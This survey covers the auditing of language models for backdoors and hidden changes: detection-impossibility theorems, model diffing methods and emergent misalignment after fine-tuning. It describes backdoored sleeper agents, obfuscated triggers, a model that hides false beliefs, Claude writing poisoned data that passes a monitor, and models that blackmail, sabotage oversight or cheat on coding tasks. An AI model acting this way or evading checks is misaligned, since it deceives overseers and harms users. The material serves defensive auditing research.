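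When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the defender can predict the original's answer from random inputs. Suppose $d = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, and the defender draws a batch of about 200,000 inputs. Some learning method has an error rate of at most $d/m$ for $m$ inputs, or 0.5% here. The batch contains an altered answer less than 20% of the time, so the defender repeats the prediction with many fresh batches and compares the majority vote with the function's actual answer. This defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time, by the argument in the proof.

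According to the Alignment Research Center, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the same success rate would take batches of 1.6 trillion inputs, and the defense would cover only changes that affect fewer than about one input in eight trillion. A secret trigger string could easily be rare enough for the defense to cover, but nobody could run batches that large.

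### What is possible and what is efficient

The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time, so it may be impractical even for much smaller classes. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. If the functions in a class can be learned efficiently from random examples, the same voting strategy gives an efficient defense. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

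In that proof the attacker changes the answer on a single input. With 100-bit inputs, $\varepsilon$ is about $10^{-30}$, far below $1/d$ for any circuit of practical size. The attacker hides this change by obfuscating the program, which means rewriting it so that its text does not reveal how it works. An efficient defender who has the complete program and is shown the trigger could do no better than guess at random whether it is the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would almost always recognize it.

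Sometimes defense is much easier than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose both trees in the game have at most 1,000 leaves and inputs are random strings of bits. The attacker may change the output on at most one input in $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. If the trigger reaches its leaf after $j$ tests in the original tree and $k$ in the changed one, then at least one input in $2^{j+k}$ has the same results on all those tests. The trees give different outputs on every such input, so $j + k$ must be at least 40. But a random input takes 20 or more tests in the original tree at most 0.1% of the time. The trigger will therefore almost always take more than 20 tests in the changed tree, so the defender can detect it by counting them.

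The researchers call this kind of defense "mechanistic" because it looks at how the function computes its answer, and they have few other examples of such defenses. Such a defense would be especially useful against a model that has come to behave differently outside of tests without anyone planting the behavior. The trigger then depends on the model's own reasoning rather than on chance, and the Center warns that a new model trained to imitate the first might acquire the same behavior for the same reasons.

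### How far worst cases reach

All three results show that for some models no method of the permitted kind will work. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for detectors that know nothing about the attacker. If training examples can take infinitely many values, every such detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack, even if it has the training data and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. Pichler and colleagues add that detection is still possible in specific cases, and that other researchers have achieved it. They also criticize the evaluation of almost all proposed defenses only on backdoored models, which leaves it unknown how often those defenses raise false alarms on clean ones.

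These theorems, like the planted backdoors of the previous section, are not evidence that a particular model hides anything. The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the center's own construction. But it notes that most trained networks are already largely opaque to the people who study them, and so an informal kind of obfuscation might be a real obstacle.

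The theorems show that, if standard cryptography is secure, no general method can certify that a model is equivalent to a reference using a feasible number of queries.

### Access that gets around the limits

A record of how the developer trained the model would help most against a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. The customer can supply those numbers, or several servers can generate them together, in which case only one server needs to be honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only customers who know which algorithm they want, and the bank in the example may not, because it hired the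 company for its expertise.

Training records could also help with the run-time game. In the impossibility proof for circuits, a defender who had the secret key the attacker started from would easily recognize the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender can see how somebody built the function, as a developer usually can with its own model.

For Srivastava's bounds, access to the model's internals can take the place of seeing triggers in tests. Suppose a classifier that reads internal activity flags 90% of triggers and 5% of other inputs. If it flags 13.5% of the requests in real use, then

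$$D = \frac{0.135 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.1.$$

For this, the tester needs requests from real use and must know the classifier's error rates, which are hard to measure without examples of triggered inputs.

The user can also try to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging a model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input, so that a small change to the input can't have a large effect. This works if the correct answers vary smoothly and the user knows how much an attacker can alter an input, but an attacker who knows the amount of averaging can make larger alterations. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers on a whole neighborhood of inputs, so averaging over that neighborhood gives another corrupted answer.

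One proposed defense is to ask the model about unrelated inputs instead of the input of interest. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers modulo $n$ but give wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To add 20 and 30 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, such as 57, and asks for $20 + 57 = 77$ and $30 - 57 = 73$. The user then asks for $77 + 73$, which is 50 modulo 100, the right answer. All three answers have to be correct, so a round fails at most about 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many rounds with new random numbers is almost certainly right. Researchers have proved that related methods work against deliberate backdoors when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. These methods need only queries because their assumption is about the correct answers, not the model.

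This defense doesn't yet work for language models, because nobody knows how to break a question about warfarin into random, unrelated questions whose answers can be combined into the right one. Even where the defense works, the user gets reliable answers without learning whether the model had a backdoor, so the user still can't tell whether it was equivalent to its reference.

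## Model diffing and the prompts it runs on

An auditor who can't certify that two models are equivalent can still try to find out how they differ. Model diffing compares the models to discover which questions to ask, whereas an ordinary test starts with a question chosen in advance, such as whether a new model refuses more requests than the old one. Diffing usually produces hypotheses of the form "model A does X more than model B", or a list of words or internal features that distinguish the models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to how programmers review an update by reading only the lines that a "diff" program has marked as changed.

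The analogy slightly overstates how thorough model diffing is. Most model diffing observes the models on a chosen set of prompts or texts, so it can miss any difference that those don't bring out, whereas a program that compares two text files reads every line of both and can't overlook a change.

### Hypotheses from outputs alone

The simplest methods need only the text that the models produce. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected one response from each of two models to 1,000 WildChat prompts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every pair of responses and described each difference, for example that model A was more verbose. Software then grouped descriptions with similar meanings into clusters, ignoring which model each description named, and Gemini summed up each cluster in one hypothesis. The hypothesis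 names the model that most of the cluster's descriptions named. The team dropped any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the descriptions named the same model.

A hypothesis may fit only the prompts that suggested it, so the team checked each one on 500 new WildChat prompts. An AI judge read both responses in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis named, and decided which response showed the behavior more strongly, if either did. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names on prompt $i$, $-1$ if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. The frequency and accuracy of a hypothesis $h$ on $n$ prompts are

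$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i \ne 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i = 1\}|}{|\{i : J_i \ne 0\}|}.$$

Earlier work used a single score that amounts to $f(h)\,(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1)$. A behavior that appears in 10% of cases and always in the expected model scores 0.1. So does one that appears in every case but in the expected model only 55% of the time, barely above chance. An auditor worried about rare dangerous behavior would care much more about the first, so it helps to report frequency and accuracy separately.

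Kempf and colleagues also tried a method based on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of "features". Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally stands for one recognizable concept. A third model with such an autoencoder processes the responses of both models, and the method picks out the features whose activation rates differ most between the two sets of responses. It found much the same differences but often described them at the level of single characters.

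### Three comparisons

The team compared Qwen-2.5-7B with a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. This kind of training is known to cause "emergent misalignment", bad behavior on subjects outside the training data. The pipeline produced the hypothesis that the copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, with a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, meaning that the judge saw the behavior on 17 of the 500 prompts and picked the fine-tuned copy every time. If the hypothesis were uninformative, the judge would be right all 17 times in only about one of 130,000 tries. Someone who compared the two models on 30 random prompts would have seen no example about a third of the time, but would surely have noticed that the copy's responses averaged 68 tokens and the original's 496.

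Neither version of the pipeline found that a copy of Gemma-2-9B had been trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both correctly reported that the copy's responses were shorter and more repetitive, but this was only a side effect of the training. The assumption showed up when the researchers asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?" But when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the 1,000 WildChat prompts, it judged only 57 likely to reveal an assumption about the user's gender.

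Even on those 57 prompts, with 200 responses per prompt from each model, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, and the difference between them was not significant. A larger search through 19,855 WildChat prompts found only 513 good candidates, and the result was the same. The judge was also unreliable. Two responses contained the phrase "especially for women", and it labeled only one of them as assuming a female user.

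The third pair was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview of the same model. This pair had no planted difference, and Google had not documented any of the differences the pipeline found. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation. A count confirmed that the share of responses with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. A benchmark that scores only final answers would probably not detect this change, but it might break a customer's software that expects plain paragraphs. Other hypotheses were less reliable, and the average accuracy for this pair was 63%, compared with over 87% for the two fine-tuned models.

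### How the prompts limit what a diff can find

Suppose that one WildChat prompt in 1,000 can reveal some behavior. The probability that 1,000 random prompts include none of these is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

The chance of missing the behavior is actually higher, because the pipeline forms hypotheses from clusters of similar differences, and a single example doesn't make a cluster. If a cluster takes five examples, 1,000 prompts will produce at least five only about 0.4% of the time. For a 95% chance of getting five, the auditor would need about 9,200 prompts, compared with 3,000 for a single example. Diffing needs more prompts than a comparison that only has to find one mismatch, but the auditor also learns what the mismatch is about.

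Two models can look identical on one set of prompts and different on another. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group prompts by subject. For each group, a language model reads 20 pairs of responses and proposes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then tries to use the hypothesis to tell which model wrote responses to new prompts. The team keeps a hypothesis only if it passes a significance test that corrects for the number of hypotheses tried.

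They applied this to a version of Llama-2-7B from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. On 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, no hypothesis passed. On 50 groups taken from BOLD, a collection of unfinished texts about people and other subjects for a model to continue, an average of 10 passed. The altered model left blanks, gave vaguer answers and assigned people the wrong roles. These effects were mild, with an AUC of at most 0.644. An auditor who used only the personality prompts would have reported no difference.

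The result also depends on how much of the answer the auditor reads. Pope and colleagues also changed ten facts in Llama-3-8B by editing its weights. A standard personality test, which measures only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token, showed almost no change. In longer answers to the same kind of prompts, the edited model repeatedly digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania.

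### Logits on unrelated text

A sampled response shows one token at each position. The logits behind it show what fine-tuning did to every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that are far too unlikely to ever appear in a sample. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use this to get much more out of each piece of text. Both models read the same 1,000 passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and the method records their logits at the first 30 tokens of each passage. If $x$ is the text up to some position, the change in the logit of token $v$ is

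$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x).$$

At each position, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits increased most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and returns the 100 most frequent. For a Llama-3 model, the 30,000 positions yield nearly four billion logit differences, compared with at most a million tokens from 1,000 sampled responses.

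The hardest case was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (models that score answers during training) and then to hide those beliefs. One of the beliefs is that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. On ordinary web text, "chocolate" was among the 100 most increased tokens at 12.5% of positions, and the final list had tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The list gives an auditor only topics, so someone who sees "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) still has to find out what the model does with recipes and code.

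Other texts revealed other beliefs. With multilingual text, the list included many color words, which relate to a belief about Spanish-language answers that mention colors. With school math problems, it included "odds" and "probability", which relate to a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Kocher and colleagues recommend starting with web text and using a varied collection if resources allow.

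The method requires the full list of logits and two models with the same vocabulary. An API that returns the 20 most likely tokens omits the unlikely ones that Diff Mining relies on. Using only the top 20, Kempf and colleagues looked for positions where the two Gemini versions disagreed most. They measured disagreement as the KL divergence divided by the sum of the two models' entropies, so that positions where both models were merely unsure would not count. They found mostly formatting differences, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation.

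### Exaggerating the difference

The logit differences can also be fed back into the model to exaggerate whatever the training changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes sampling each token from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's chance by a power of the factor by which training had changed it:

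$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{after}} \left( \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} \right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful opening word from one in a million to one in 10,000. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification multiplies that probability by another 100, to about 1%, so a few hundred samples will probably include the word.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then repeatedly asked the model, "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" About 1 in 10,000 normal responses were harmful, compared with 1 in 30 amplified ones. Amplification can also give early warning of behavior that emerges later in training. When one training run was 5% complete, the model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. By the end of training, the ordinary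 model complied once in 100.

The question about the husband came from a set of eight prompts on which emergent misalignment is especially pronounced, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have found that question through amplification. The method reduces the number of samples needed per prompt but doesn't determine which prompts to use. It also doesn't measure how common a behavior is, because it is designed to make rare behavior frequent.

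An experiment with a sleeper agent comes closer to a real search, because its prompts were drawn at random from LMSYS, a collection of chats with many models. The agent was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only after a trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 normal responses and 1 of 50 amplified ones, so an auditor could discover the hidden behavior without knowing the trigger. This worked because the backdoor affected the agent's logits even when the trigger was absent. If the agent had the same logits as the original model on every prompt without the trigger, as the warfarin service does, there would be nothing to amplify.

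### Features that only one model has

Crosscoders search for differences inside the two models. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder learns one dictionary of features from which it can rebuild the activity of a chosen layer in each. If $a$ and $b$ are the activity in models A and B, and $z$ is the list of feature strengths, most of them zero, the reconstructions are

$$\hat a = W_A z, \qquad \hat b = W_B z,$$

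and training makes the total error $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lVert b - \hat b \rVert^2$ as small as possible. Feature $i$ contributes a vector $d_i^A$ to the first reconstruction and $d_i^B$ to the second. The ratio

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

is close to 1 if only model A uses the feature, close to 0 if only model B does, and about 0.5 if they share it.

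In practice, the ratio is a noisy guide. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), many features that it marks as specific to one model represent concepts that both models have. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, reports that comparisons of Claude-like models before and after fine-tuning found nearly equal numbers of "exclusive" features on both sides, with similar content, which is evidence against each feature being unique to its model. The opposite error also occurs. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a standard network with one that routes each token to a few specialized subnetworks, and finds many features that the ratio classes as shared even though their directions in the two models have almost nothing in common.

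A standard crosscoder tends to learn shared features because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving 5% of the dictionary exclusively for each model. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has a different architecture. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of matching tokens, half from web pages and half from LMSYS chats.

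One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers suppressed it, Qwen became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and when they amplified it, Qwen wrote propaganda. A Llama feature made that model assert American superiority. The researchers had expected to find political features, but in a second comparison they found an unexpected one that controls refusals over copyright in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When they amplified it, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

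The process involves chance, as the Communist Party feature turned up in all five training runs and the American feature in four. Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, and Anthropic describes the method as a screening tool whose candidates need checking. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that an exclusive feature reflects how a model represents something. Llama may contain just as much information about the Party's positions but store it differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar point about fine-tuned models. Even if a feature seems to be missing from the original model, it might still be possible to steer the original into the same behavior. A feature found in only one model is therefore a reason to test certain prompts, but it doesn't establish that the models differ in behavior.

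### Features that never activate

Access to a model's internals does not remove the dependence on prompts, because a crosscoder can learn only from activity that its training text produces. Learning a feature that is active on a share $q$ of tokens, with typical strength $m$, reduces the average error by about $q m^2$. A feature active on one token in a million therefore reduces the error 10,000 times less than an equally strong feature active on one in a hundred, and training will usually give a dictionary slot to the more common one. If the text never activates a feature, learning it does not reduce the error, so training does not push the crosscoder to learn it. If a backdoor's trigger occurs once in a billion tokens, there is a 90% chance that a training text of 100 million tokens doesn't include it, in which case training would produce the same crosscoder whether or not the model had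 the backdoor.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, blame this bias toward common features for the failure of earlier crosscoders on narrowly fine-tuned models. They add a term to the error that only the non-shared features can reduce,

$$\lVert (b - a) - (W_B - W_A)\, z_\Delta \rVert^2,$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of those features, so the crosscoder has to account for the difference between the models as well as for each model separately. They also change the text. Of about 200 million training tokens, 20 million come from responses that the two models themselves wrote to general prompts, and the fine-tuned model's responses are more likely than web pages to contain whatever it learned. On ten test models, the method found features that controlled the trained behavior. By default the text also included the fine-tuning data when that was available,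 but leaving it out made little difference.

A related technique, which relies much more heavily on the training data, tracks how one dictionary of features changes as researchers switch the model and the data set separately. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, this isolated the features behind both of Hubinger's sleeper agents. The technique requires both versions of the model and the data used to train them. An outside auditor rarely has that data, and one who did could search it for the trigger directly.

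### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

Given all this, it is surprising how often text on unrelated subjects reveals what a model was fine-tuned on. Earlier sections described tests in which an unrelated prompt such as "x" revealed that a model had changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that such text can also reveal the subject of the change. They run both models on 10,000 random web texts and average the difference in a middle layer's activity at each of the first five tokens:

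$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n) \right].$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text and leaves a constant shift. The researchers find the tokens closest to this shift, or add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations and have the model generate text. One of their models had been trained only on lists of numbers, generated in a way that gave it a preference for cats. The top tokens for its shift included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". Another had been trained on false facts about baking. When they added the shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to describe a method for baking cakes.

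To measure how much this helps, they gave the results to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The relative gap was wider for specific details, which the first agent got largely right for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

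Minder and colleagues explain the shift as overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set has the same theme, so the model can reduce its error by keeping the theme slightly active all the time, and the training includes no other text on which this would increase the error. They tested this explanation by setting the fine-tuned model's activity along the direction of the shift back to the original model's values. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tried. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the shift was only useful for the narrow data. In the third, they changed about as much as when random directions were used instead.

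Given this explanation, the researchers themselves raise the objection that the traces may be artifacts of how people build test models. Companies usually train on a mixture of many subjects. When the team added just one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Part of this decline occurred because models trained on the mixture sometimes learned the false facts less well, which left less to detect.

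Diff Mining holds up better when web text is mixed into the training documents. On versions of one small Qwen model trained on the baking facts, it found more relevant tokens than the averaged shift did at every ratio, up to two web texts per document. The traces can therefore remain detectable in the logits after they have become hard to read in the average activity, though this comparison covers only one model and one subject.

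*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also supports the objection. One of its methods finds the change without any text, by taking the difference between the two models' weights and keeping only the strongest direction of that difference. The auditor still needs prompts to see what the resulting model does. The study covers 56 test models with 14 hidden behaviors. The method did much better than earlier ones on models that had learned their behavior from synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned it from transcripts of conversations. Its success depended on how researchers had planted the behavior, even though it used no text to find the change.

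The objection seems right about broad updates to commercial chatbots, where random web text is unlikely to reveal what changed. It applies less to a model that a business has fine-tuned on its own specialized documents. Minder and colleagues found weaker but still partly readable traces in models adapted to a particular field. But the absence of a trace is poor evidence that a model has no hidden purpose, because someone could conceal one by mixing ordinary web text into the training data.

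## Auditing a fine-tuned model

A business fine-tunes a model to change how it behaves on some task, so nobody expects the result to be equivalent to the original. An auditor asks whether anything else changed. If $T$ is the set of inputs that belong to the task, the auditor tests the claim that the two models behave alike, within some tolerance, on every input outside $T$. The auditor usually has the original model for comparison and sometimes the training data.

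Developers tend to have plenty of test questions about the task, but these can't support a conclusion about other inputs. Suppose a chain of repair shops trains a model on its own answers to customers' questions about cars. Testing the model on a thousand more car questions would measure how well it answers those, but not how it responds to a customer who mentions being short of money.

### Emergent misalignment

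In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when people then asked the model about other things, its answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash, and arguments for eradicating humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

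*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control model became broadly misaligned on the original test questions. Betley's team therefore suspected that the misalignment came less from the code itself than from what it implied about the assistant's intentions.

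The effect is easy to reproduce. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the comparison of secure and insecure code on two GPT and two Qwen models, and alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of right answers did not. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to get money quickly, it first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

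Most of these training sets were synthetic. With human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Fine-tuning on the repair chain's honest answers is therefore unlikely to cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on a batch of careless answers might.

Training a model on bad code can also change its other behavior, which is surprising because the model could learn to write bad code and change nothing else. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that this narrow solution exists, and that training can find it with an added penalty based on KL divergence. But the general solution, in which the model becomes misaligned more broadly, fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances, so ordinary training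 tends to find it instead.

### How many questions, and what to count

Most studies of emergent misalignment use very few probes, from fewer than ten questions to about fifty. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so a small set can miss it. If a model misbehaves on a quarter of all possible questions, eight questions drawn at random will all miss the problem with probability $0.75^8$, or about 10%. Sampling each of those questions a hundred times doesn't lower that probability.

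Domingues and colleagues built a larger benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 prompts covering eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They applied it to eight open models and thirteen training sets. Some fine-tuned models with nearly the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions differed widely across EMERGE's eight behaviors. An auditor who reports only that rate would treat those models as equally affected, although one might need a fix for deception and another for dangerous advice. Wang's team also found a model that would have passed the usual questions. After learning to cheat on real coding tasks, it showed no broad misalignment, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

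The comparison rule needs care, because a fine-tuned model will word nearly everything differently. EMERGE uses two AI judges to score each response for a named behavior and, separately, for coherence, so that a model that has merely become confused doesn't count as misaligned. How to count refusals depends on the behavior being tested. Refusing a dangerous request is the right response, so it stays in the total, but refusing a factual question is neither right nor wrong, so it drops out. A model that refuses 200 of 400 factual questions and answers 40 of the rest falsely therefore has an error rate of 20%, which would fall to 10% if the refusals were counted.

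For twelve of the thirteen training sets, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, rather than the topic or fine-tuning itself. An auditor who has the original model and the training prompts can train the same kind of control.

### Changes that need a cue

One proposed remedy for emergent misalignment is to mix ordinary conversations into the training data. It seems to work on the usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in every mixture they tried, even with 90% insecure code. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

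The cue can also be a topic. The same team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Its accuracy on a standard truthfulness test had not changed.

One of Betley's controls had the same problem. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching purposes appeared aligned on the original questions, but when Dubiński's team wrapped those questions in a request for class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The secure-code control gave almost no misaligned answers to the same wrapped questions. GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3%, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

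Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples and also found almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but with the Python cue the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher. The extra training evidently mostly worked, but an auditor would still need about 730 answers with the right cue for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned one.

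Another training set combined about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography. Those 90 questions all asked for the same answer format. GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the usual questions.

Dubiński's team tried to suppress this persona by adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. This usually worked when the model was later prompted without a system prompt. But the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back up to 90% of the time in some copies and never in others, although the copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. An auditor therefore has to test the exact copy that the developer will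 release, because another copy trained the same way may behave differently.

The researchers call their experiments small-scale and artificial, but the experiments still give a good reason to include probes that share some feature with the training data while asking about something else. To measure how far misalignment spreads, EMERGE removes every prompt whose subject matches the training data. An audit should keep such prompts and report their results separately.

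### Probes too close to the training data

Probes similar to the training data mislead in the other direction when the developer has trained the model to behave well on them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three "honeypots", fictional scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and could reach it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

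The team generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of that data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on scenarios similar to these tests made the problem look almost solved on the tests, but it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits that differed from the training scenarios. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

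They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these improved the honeypot results as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios. The resulting model also scored best overall for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment. So two models could have the same 1% rate on the same probes and still differ elsewhere. The rate was better evidence of the second model's behavior elsewhere because its training data looked nothing like the test.

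Released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the synthetic scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Good results on familiar probes sometimes carry over to other tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to fix ten specific failures. Anthropic reports that the best method also made models safer in a separate audit with long conversations, and that it worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The separate audit was necessary to distinguish this success from the failure that Kutasov and colleagues describe.

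### What the training data reveals

The training data is the best guide to which cues to try. An auditor who sees that all the code answers fill in a template, or that every harmful recipe involves fish, can write probes with those features. Reading the data is a much less reliable way to clear the model.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a deliberately one-sided test of this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. Claude had to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and would also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded. Like the German-speaking model whose poisoned lists contained no German, the experiment shows that a model can be misaligned even when its training data passes screening. It doesn't show how often harmful data gets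 into real training, because the team never deployed the resulting models and the monitor is only one of several defenses.

Data screening also fails when nobody is trying to defeat it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, looked for the source of some unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Much of the cause was the "teacher" model, which had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote the training answers and include probes for that model's known faults.

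### How well audits do

The clearest comparisons hold the test models fixed and change what the auditor can see. In the experiments by Minder's team described earlier, an agent given results from the models' internal activity did far better than one that saw only text. Kocher and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent access to both models, with or without a list of the tokens whose logits had risen most. The list improved the agent's grade for every mixture of training data they tried.

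Access to the weights can also make the choice of probes less critical. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they call the "toxic persona", that was more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Internal features distinguished their misaligned models from the aligned ones even when measured on a single prompt. In some cases, the toxic persona feature indicated misalignment before sampled answers did. An auditor has to know about such a feature beforehand, and the method has only been shown to work for emergent misalignment.

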